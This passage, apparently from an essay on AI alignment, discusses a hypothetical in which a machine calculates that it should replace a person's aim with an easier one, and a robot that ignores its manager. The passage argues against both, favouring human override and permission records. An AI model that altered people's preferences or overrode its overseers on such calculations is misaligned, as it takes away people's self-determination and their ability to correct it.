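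A machine that is unsure of a person's true reward might change what she wants, even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose she can earn at most 10 points over her lifetime because her current aim is hard to satisfy. The machine could give her an easier aim that would earn 100 points, though it is 99% sure that the new aim wouldn't count as her true reward. If pursuing the new aim still earned 9.5 points by her old one, the expected total would be 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. That is more than 10, so by this calculation the machine should replace her aim.

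Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination, and this omission is the best reply to the argument. Most people want to run their own lives, even if they sometimes do it badly, and a reward that included this preference would heavily penalize a takeover. But people rarely state it. A machine that gives this preference no weight makes the same mistake as a robot that ignores an unstated ban, with far worse consequences.

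The argument therefore doesn't refute Milli and colleagues. A robot that can only choose its own route may serve a careless manager better by sometimes ignoring him. But the case for letting it do so weakens as it gains power over him, because gaps in its model of what he wants can then do more harm. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always complies may be unsafe, but that people must be able to overrule its refusals in at least some situations, because machines can be wrong too.

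Designers can also take some decisions out of the calculation. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as options within a single decision, but they keep a separate record of what the machine is permitted to do. Only verified consent or a verified change in the rules can alter that record, so the machine can't infer permission from someone's behaviour, however confident it is.

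If the delivery robot needed permission for each room, it would stay out of an unlisted one even if it put the probability of a ban at 0.5%. It would lose 2 points on every delivery until somebody approved the room, but it would no longer rely on its guesses about the manager and the porter.
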